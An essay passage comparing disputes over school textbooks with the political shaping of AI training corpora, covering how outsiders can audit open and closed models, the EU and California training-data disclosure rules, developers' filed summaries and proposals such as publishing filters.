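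### Reading the text and finding someone to petition

The Gablers could read a history textbook in a few days and object to particular sentences. Nobody can do that with a training corpus, because reading it would take tens of thousands of years, and most developers don't publish theirs. Opponents of a schoolbook can also see what it leaves out, because it is short and has a table of contents, whereas a subject missing from a corpus is very hard to notice.

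The size of a corpus also limits how precisely the people in charge of it can use it to teach a particular view. A textbook author can write the exact sentence that a ministry wants and put it in front of every pupil, but no one chooses a corpus line by line.

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning are the training text most like a schoolbook, and a set of them can be small enough for a committee to read. The 1,000 examples used in LIMA would fill only a few thick books. If the history of schoolbooks is a guide, people are more likely to try to insert their own wording into these examples than into the web text.

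People who objected to a schoolbook also had official ways to challenge it. Texas had an elected board that held public hearings, and Ienaga could sue a ministry. *Beyond Sound Fury* (Kunzman, 2024), a study of civics teaching in Texas, describes disputes about the curriculum in the legislature and in school board elections, and about the books on classroom shelves. A person who objects to a model's training corpus can write to the company, but the company has no duty to hold a hearing. If the objection concerns a filter that several companies have copied, or the contents of Common Crawl, there may be no single body that can correct the problem.

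Naming the authority responsible for textbooks does not guarantee critics a fair hearing, though. China has had a National Textbook Commission since 2017, and according to The China Story's *The Changing ‘Dream’ in the Classroom*, the education ministry said the new books would "adhere to the correct political direction". Critics can know who is responsible for such books, but that is of limited use if they can't safely oppose them.

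### Local variation and the reach of one decision

Separate authorities can end up with similar books. Adukia and Harrison (2026) compared textbooks from Texas and California between 1980 and 2022 and found those used in public schools substantially similar, despite the states' political differences. They attribute this to publishers' need to serve a national market while meeting each state's standards, and they found signs that changes to one state's standards affected books elsewhere. That gives some support to the old claim about the influence of Texas, but it also suggests that California's requirements affect what Texan pupils read. Books for religious private schools, which sell to a different market, put more emphasis on religion and character.

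Open corpora are alike because their makers use the same source and the same measure of success, much as textbooks are alike because their publishers share customers. The religious schoolbooks show that variety can survive when a separate group of buyers wants something different and is large enough to pay for it. Tilde's model for European languages and the Māori community's models are small examples of this.

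The two differ more in the reach of a single decision. A curriculum reform reaches one age group at a time within one country, and China took six years to introduce its new books. A new model can reach users of every age in many countries within days, but it reaches them less intensively. Chinese pupils had to study the politics textbook for an exam that helped decide which university they could attend, whereas nobody has to memorise what an assistant says about immigration, and many users never ask about it.

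### Teachers, post-training and later correction

Teachers can change what pupils take from a schoolbook, as post-training can change what users get from a model's training corpus. Charlotte's superintendent relied on this when he left teachers to correct the books' errors. Teachers also respond to official standards. Arold found that biology teachers spent more time on evolution in states whose standards covered it more fully, though the standards did not change how they expressed their own opinions about it. NSTA, the American association of science teachers, reports that later standards pushed both new and experienced teachers to improve their knowledge of the subject.

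Thousands of teachers work separately, so each correction, good or bad, affects only one classroom. Post-training changes the model for everyone at once, though it is far more thorough at removing some of what the model learned from the corpus than at removing the rest.

Teachers are also fairly independent of the ministry that approves their textbooks, because it doesn't supervise every lesson. But the company that selects a model's corpus usually does the post-training too, so if its staff share a slant in the text or don't notice it, they are unlikely to correct it later. Models with published weights are an exception, because another company can retrain them, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1.

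A developer can retrain or replace a model within months, but a person's upbringing can't be redone. Many Germans born in the 1930s still held the beliefs of their childhood in their sixties and seventies. Retraining a model doesn't change the minds of people who believed its earlier answers, however, and other models may learn from those answers. Other companies' models have already picked up GPT-3.5's tendency to stay neutral through WildChat, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations.

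### What the lack of a fight over corpora means

People fought over schoolbooks largely because they could see who controlled them. Rutherford printed her test, Texas published its list, and the Japanese ministry told Ienaga which passages to change. Few people protested control that was hard to see. Most scholars overlooked the unannounced edits in the Siku Quanshu, and a pupil with a "mint julep" history book had no reason to suspect that another edition existed.

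The absence of a public dispute over a particular corpus doesn't show that people accept it, because they can't consent to a choice they have never heard of. It doesn't show that they have a grievance either. They might find the choice harmless or not care about it, and nobody can tell until they have had the chance to examine it.

Disclosing how training data was chosen would let people contest the choice, but it would not necessarily weaken its effect. China's government announced what it wanted its textbooks to achieve, and they still changed students' minds. The case for openness therefore has to rest on what opponents can do with the information, not only on the hope that informed readers will discount what they read.

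One reply is that the fight over political bias in AI has already begun, with Trump's order, Vance's speech and constant testing by researchers and journalists. Nearly all of this concerns the models' answers, which is a sensible focus because the answers are what people read. The Gablers judged textbooks by their contents and didn't need to know what the writers had studied. If an assistant treats both sides of the immigration debate fairly, the politics of the documents it was trained on matter much less.

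But an assistant's answers are harder to challenge than a textbook's pages. The Texas board member who wanted a page and line from every critic could check the passage in the same book. An assistant may answer the next person differently, and its developer can fix the answers critics complained about while leaving similar ones on less prominent subjects unchanged. A critic who finds a slanted answer on immigration still can't tell from it whether a quality filter, the mixture of sources or a few hundred example conversations produced the slant, and so doesn't know which decision to challenge.

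## How outsiders can inspect and challenge a corpus

A critic who wants to know why an assistant gives a slanted answer on immigration has to trace the answer back to the decision behind it. That is feasible for an open model such as OLMo 3, because the Allen Institute publishes the training corpus and copies of the model from different stages of training. For GPT or Claude, the critic has only indirect tests and whatever the law requires the company to publish.

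### Sampling and labelling an open corpus

The reviewer starts by drawing a random sample. Ceron and colleagues put Dolma 3, the OLMo 3 pretraining corpus, at 4.05 terabytes, which takes about nine hours to download over a gigabit connection. A reviewer with less time can download just some of the files, as Deas and colleagues did when they took 250 gigabytes from each of four very large corpora. The reviewer has to pick files at random rather than take the first ones in the list, because developers often store documents from one source together.

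A reviewer who reads 2,000 documents by hand can only roughly estimate a corpus's political balance. About 5 per cent of documents in open corpora take a political side, so the sample should include about 100 that do. If 64 of those lean left and 36 lean right, the ratio of left to right is 1.8, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.7. For a single issue, 2,000 documents are far too few. In a sample of at least 100,000 documents from OLMo 2's corpus, only about 1,000 took a position on restricting migration, so the reviewer could expect to find about 20 at most.

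A more precise count needs a program to label the documents and people to check its labels. When native speakers checked the dialect classifier for Deas and colleagues, they confirmed the smallest share of labels where its confidence was highest and the largest share, 44.7 per cent, where its confidence was lowest. The checkers may also disagree with each other. Ceron and colleagues had two people mark whether documents supported various policies, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.89 for environmental protection but 0.48 for spending cuts.

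A lopsided count of left- and right-leaning documents shows that the corpus leans, by the reviewer's definition of left and right, but not that the model learned the lean. The reviewer also has to report what the sample left out. Ceron and colleagues excluded the code and mathematics portions of each corpus and removed non-English documents, so political content makes up a smaller share of the full training data than of their sample.

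### Rerunning the filters on rejected pages

A published corpus contains only the pages that passed the filters. To see the rest, a reviewer can run the developer's filters on raw pages from Common Crawl and compare the pages that pass with those that fail. This takes little compute per page, because developers design the filters to score billions of pages. Lucy and colleagues have released copies of the filters they tested, along with their collection of websites whose owners describe themselves. Because developers set different cutoffs, the researchers examined which pages remain when a filter keeps only the highest-scoring tenth and which are removed when it drops only the lowest-scoring tenth.

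Unequal rejection rates prove that a filter changes the mixture of text, but not that it discriminates by opinion. Reviewers most easily go wrong by overlooking this difference. Lucy and colleagues ran simple rules on length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind had used for its Gopher model. The rules removed 47 per cent of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 per cent of those from legal sites. Reading the pages suggests an explanation other than bias against women. Among the fashion and shopping pages that another type of filter scored low, the researchers found lists of product names whose original content had probably been mostly pictures.

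To test the filter for a political preference, the reviewer could write pairs of columns about immigration that match in length, style and vocabulary but take opposite sides, and run both through it. A consistent gap in scores over a few hundred pairs would be good evidence that the filter favours one side's arguments. The test would take a few days' work, and nobody seems to have published one.

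### Following an answer back through training

The reviewer can then ask the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the finished assistant the same questions. If the answers on immigration change sharply between two of these checkpoints, something in the training between them caused the change, though the comparison doesn't identify which documents were responsible.

This requires asking each question many times, because a reviewer who asks only once may mistake chance, or a base model's failure to answer, for a change of stance. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six forms, including a negation and a reversal, combined each form with 12 sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers to every combination, for a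 total of 2,160 answers per statement and about 516,000 per checkpoint. A small open model can produce that many answers on rented hardware.

OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute's free public search tool, takes an answer from an OLMo model, finds the longest distinctive runs of words that also occur exactly in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them, all within seconds. If the model writes that immigrants pay more in tax than they receive in benefits, and the tool finds the same words in a dozen documents, that proves the model could have learned the sentence from its training data. But the model may have picked up the claim from thousands of pages that phrase it differently, which an exact search won't find, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to call one of the dozen documents the source. Only retraining the model without those documents would show whether they affected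 the answer.

### Testing a closed model from outside

Nobody outside OpenAI can sample the corpus behind GPT-6 Astra, but a reviewer can use the phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues ran with Chinese state media. Testing a thousand short phrases costs very little. The reviewer must switch off web search, or the model may look the phrases up. A successful completion shows at most that the text was somewhere in the training data. A failed one does not show that the text was absent, because models do not memorise most of the documents they are trained on.

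Comparing answers across languages, as the same study did, takes more work because someone fluent in both languages has to check that the questions match. A gap proves that readers of one language get a different account, but it doesn't establish the cause. The most common mistake is to leave out control questions on unrelated subjects, such as football.

After that, the reviewer has to rely on what the company discloses.

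### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form it must take. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and open models are not exempt. A developer must name:

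- any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data it used of that type, such as text
- its crawlers, with the dates they collected data
- the top 10 per cent of the web domains it crawled, by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
- any models on the market that generated synthetic data for it

The required list of the top tenth of domains could be very revealing. In the open copy of GPT-2's training corpus, 1 per cent of domains supplied three quarters of the documents, so the top tenth would probably account for nearly all of a similar corpus. But the requirement applies only to pages that the company crawled itself. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it can name it without listing its domains.

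The template leaves out most of what a reviewer interested in values would want. Developers don't have to disclose the exact mixture of sources. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the top one starts at 10 trillion tokens, so corpora of 11 trillion and 33 trillion tokens look the same. The section on filtering covers illegal content and expressly excludes the selection of data to improve a model's abilities. The Commission deliberately left these details out to protect trade secrets, which in its view include the precise way companies curate their data. Developers can therefore keep their source weights, quality filters and the scores text must reach to pass them private, although these affect the content of the training data much more than the removal of illegal material does.

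Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

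### What the large developers filed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave types of website in the space for domain names. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, "community and general-interest sites" and regional portals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites, and gives .com, .org and .net as the endings of some domains. For Gemma 4, Google named the education, government, law and research sectors.

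None of the three answers mentions newspapers, so a reader can't tell whether a column on immigration was likely to be in the corpus, or which newspaper it would have come from. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl. OpenAI says several times that it selected data for "quality and safety" but defines neither term. Anthropic explains how it removes illegal content in a single sentence, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

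The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has been collecting and grading the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most also did not say which release of Common Crawl they had used, so outsiders cannot look up the pages. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

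AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which keeps the current grades, now counts 80 summaries. It scores each for transparency and for usefulness to someone trying to act on the information. It has graded 64 so far, including these:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
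| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades measure how much a developer discloses about a corpus, not whether the corpus is balanced, so a developer could get an A+ for fully describing a one-sided corpus.

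AIAL also lists 46 models that it thinks legally require a summary but for which it could find none, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these may not be breaches, because related models can share a summary. Still, the law has had some effect. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their data, far less detailed than the template.

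### California's law and xAI's challenge

A California law, AB 2013, has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets since January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data. As written, that last requirement comes closer to curation than anything in the EU template. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

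OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* meets the duty in five paragraphs that cover all the company's systems at once. OpenAI describes its data processing only as "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. It also writes that it began collecting data in about 2018, whereas its EU summary dates the crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to older material that OpenAI acquired later, but outsiders have no way to check this.

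xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable precisely because they are secret. It also argues that the law is too vague and forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual statements about a product, which help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. The state adds that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

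In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-transparency law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Popular AI found no decision by 28 November. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Lawfare expects the answer to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

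The case matters for Musk's plan to correct human knowledge and retrain Grok on the result. A summary under this law might be the only way for outsiders to learn whether xAI did so. But OpenAI's five-paragraph summary suggests that a company can comply without revealing such changes.

### Publishing the filters

The easiest reform would be for developers to publish their filter prompts, reference texts, pass marks and source weights. These would fill a few pages and let outsiders rerun the filters without access to the corpus. Because Hugging Face published the prompt behind FineWeb-Edu, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz could give it to students, and they found that the filter was more lenient than the students were.

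Companies would object that the recipe is a trade secret. They have a point, since better filters produce better models. xAI has argued in court that even a partial account of its sources would help rivals decide what to collect. A developer could instead give the details to a regulator or to auditors bound by confidentiality. That would protect the secret, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

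Publishing the filters would also make them easier to game. Someone who wanted to plant articles about immigration could keep rewriting them until they passed. But people who plant text can already guess that a tidy, encyclopaedic style helps, so secrecy offers limited protection. Publishing the filters only after a model has been trained would protect that model, but not the next one if the developer reuses them.

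### Keeping records as archivists do

Jo and Gebru (2020) argue in *Lessons from Archives* that people who build datasets should learn from archivists, who have long had to decide what to keep. Archivists usually write down their archive's mission and collecting policy before they acquire anything. They record where material came from and why they accepted it, and more than one person reviews the decisions. Some communities also run their own archives, so that outsiders don't decide how to represent them.

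A developer could record its reasons for each source, filter and weight, though not for each of several billion web pages. If it blocks a group of websites or counts Wikipedia three times, it could note who proposed this, what the alternatives were and what the change removed. Tilde's paragraph on why it deleted Russian documents about geopolitics is a small example.

The stronger objection is that a careful record of sources is also evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Under the EU rules, rightsholders still have to prove in national courts that a developer used their work, and the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the required summaries may expose developers to claims. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California's legislators not to make companies tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data,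 according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The legal risk gives companies a reason to resist listing individual works, but a much weaker reason to hide filter prompts or pass marks, which don't identify anyone's work.

### Outside panels and several corpora

A developer could also let a panel of outsiders with opposing views read its filter prompts, a few hundred accepted and rejected pages, and its SFT examples on contested subjects. The panel would need to hear both from people who want a text kept and from people who want it removed. The Texas textbook hearings did not allow this for a time.

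Even a panel of similar people may not agree. The three native speakers who judged texts for Deas and colleagues all had training in linguistics. They agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text (0.62 on the same scale as before). Their agreement was only 0.19 on whether the text was appropriate for a language model to produce, and slightly worse than chance on whether it reinforced a stereotype. A panel divided over immigration would presumably do no better. It could still publish its members' conflicting judgments, so that the developer would have to choose openly between them.

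Another proposal avoids the need for agreement by having different groups build different corpora. The Māori models and Tilde's European model are existing examples. Pretraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, though, so most groups could afford to vary only the midtraining or the example answers. Corpora with different names can also have much the same contents. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3 and another seven with the model Marin, so they left SmolLM3 and Marin out of their comparison. People who could choose between assistants might also pick the one that agrees with them.

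These proposals don't determine what the corpus should contain, and neither does the goal of "balance". To equalise the left-leaning and right-leaning documents in Dolma 3, the Allen Institute would have to add right-leaning documents equal to about 1.7 per cent of the corpus. That would not necessarily produce equal numbers of documents for and against immigration. Equal numbers may not be fair if 70 per cent of a country holds one view, or if most of the model's users live somewhere else. Someone could reasonably prefer to match public opinion, the views of economists, or the proportions found on the web. Each standard gives a different corpus, and choosing between them is a political decision.
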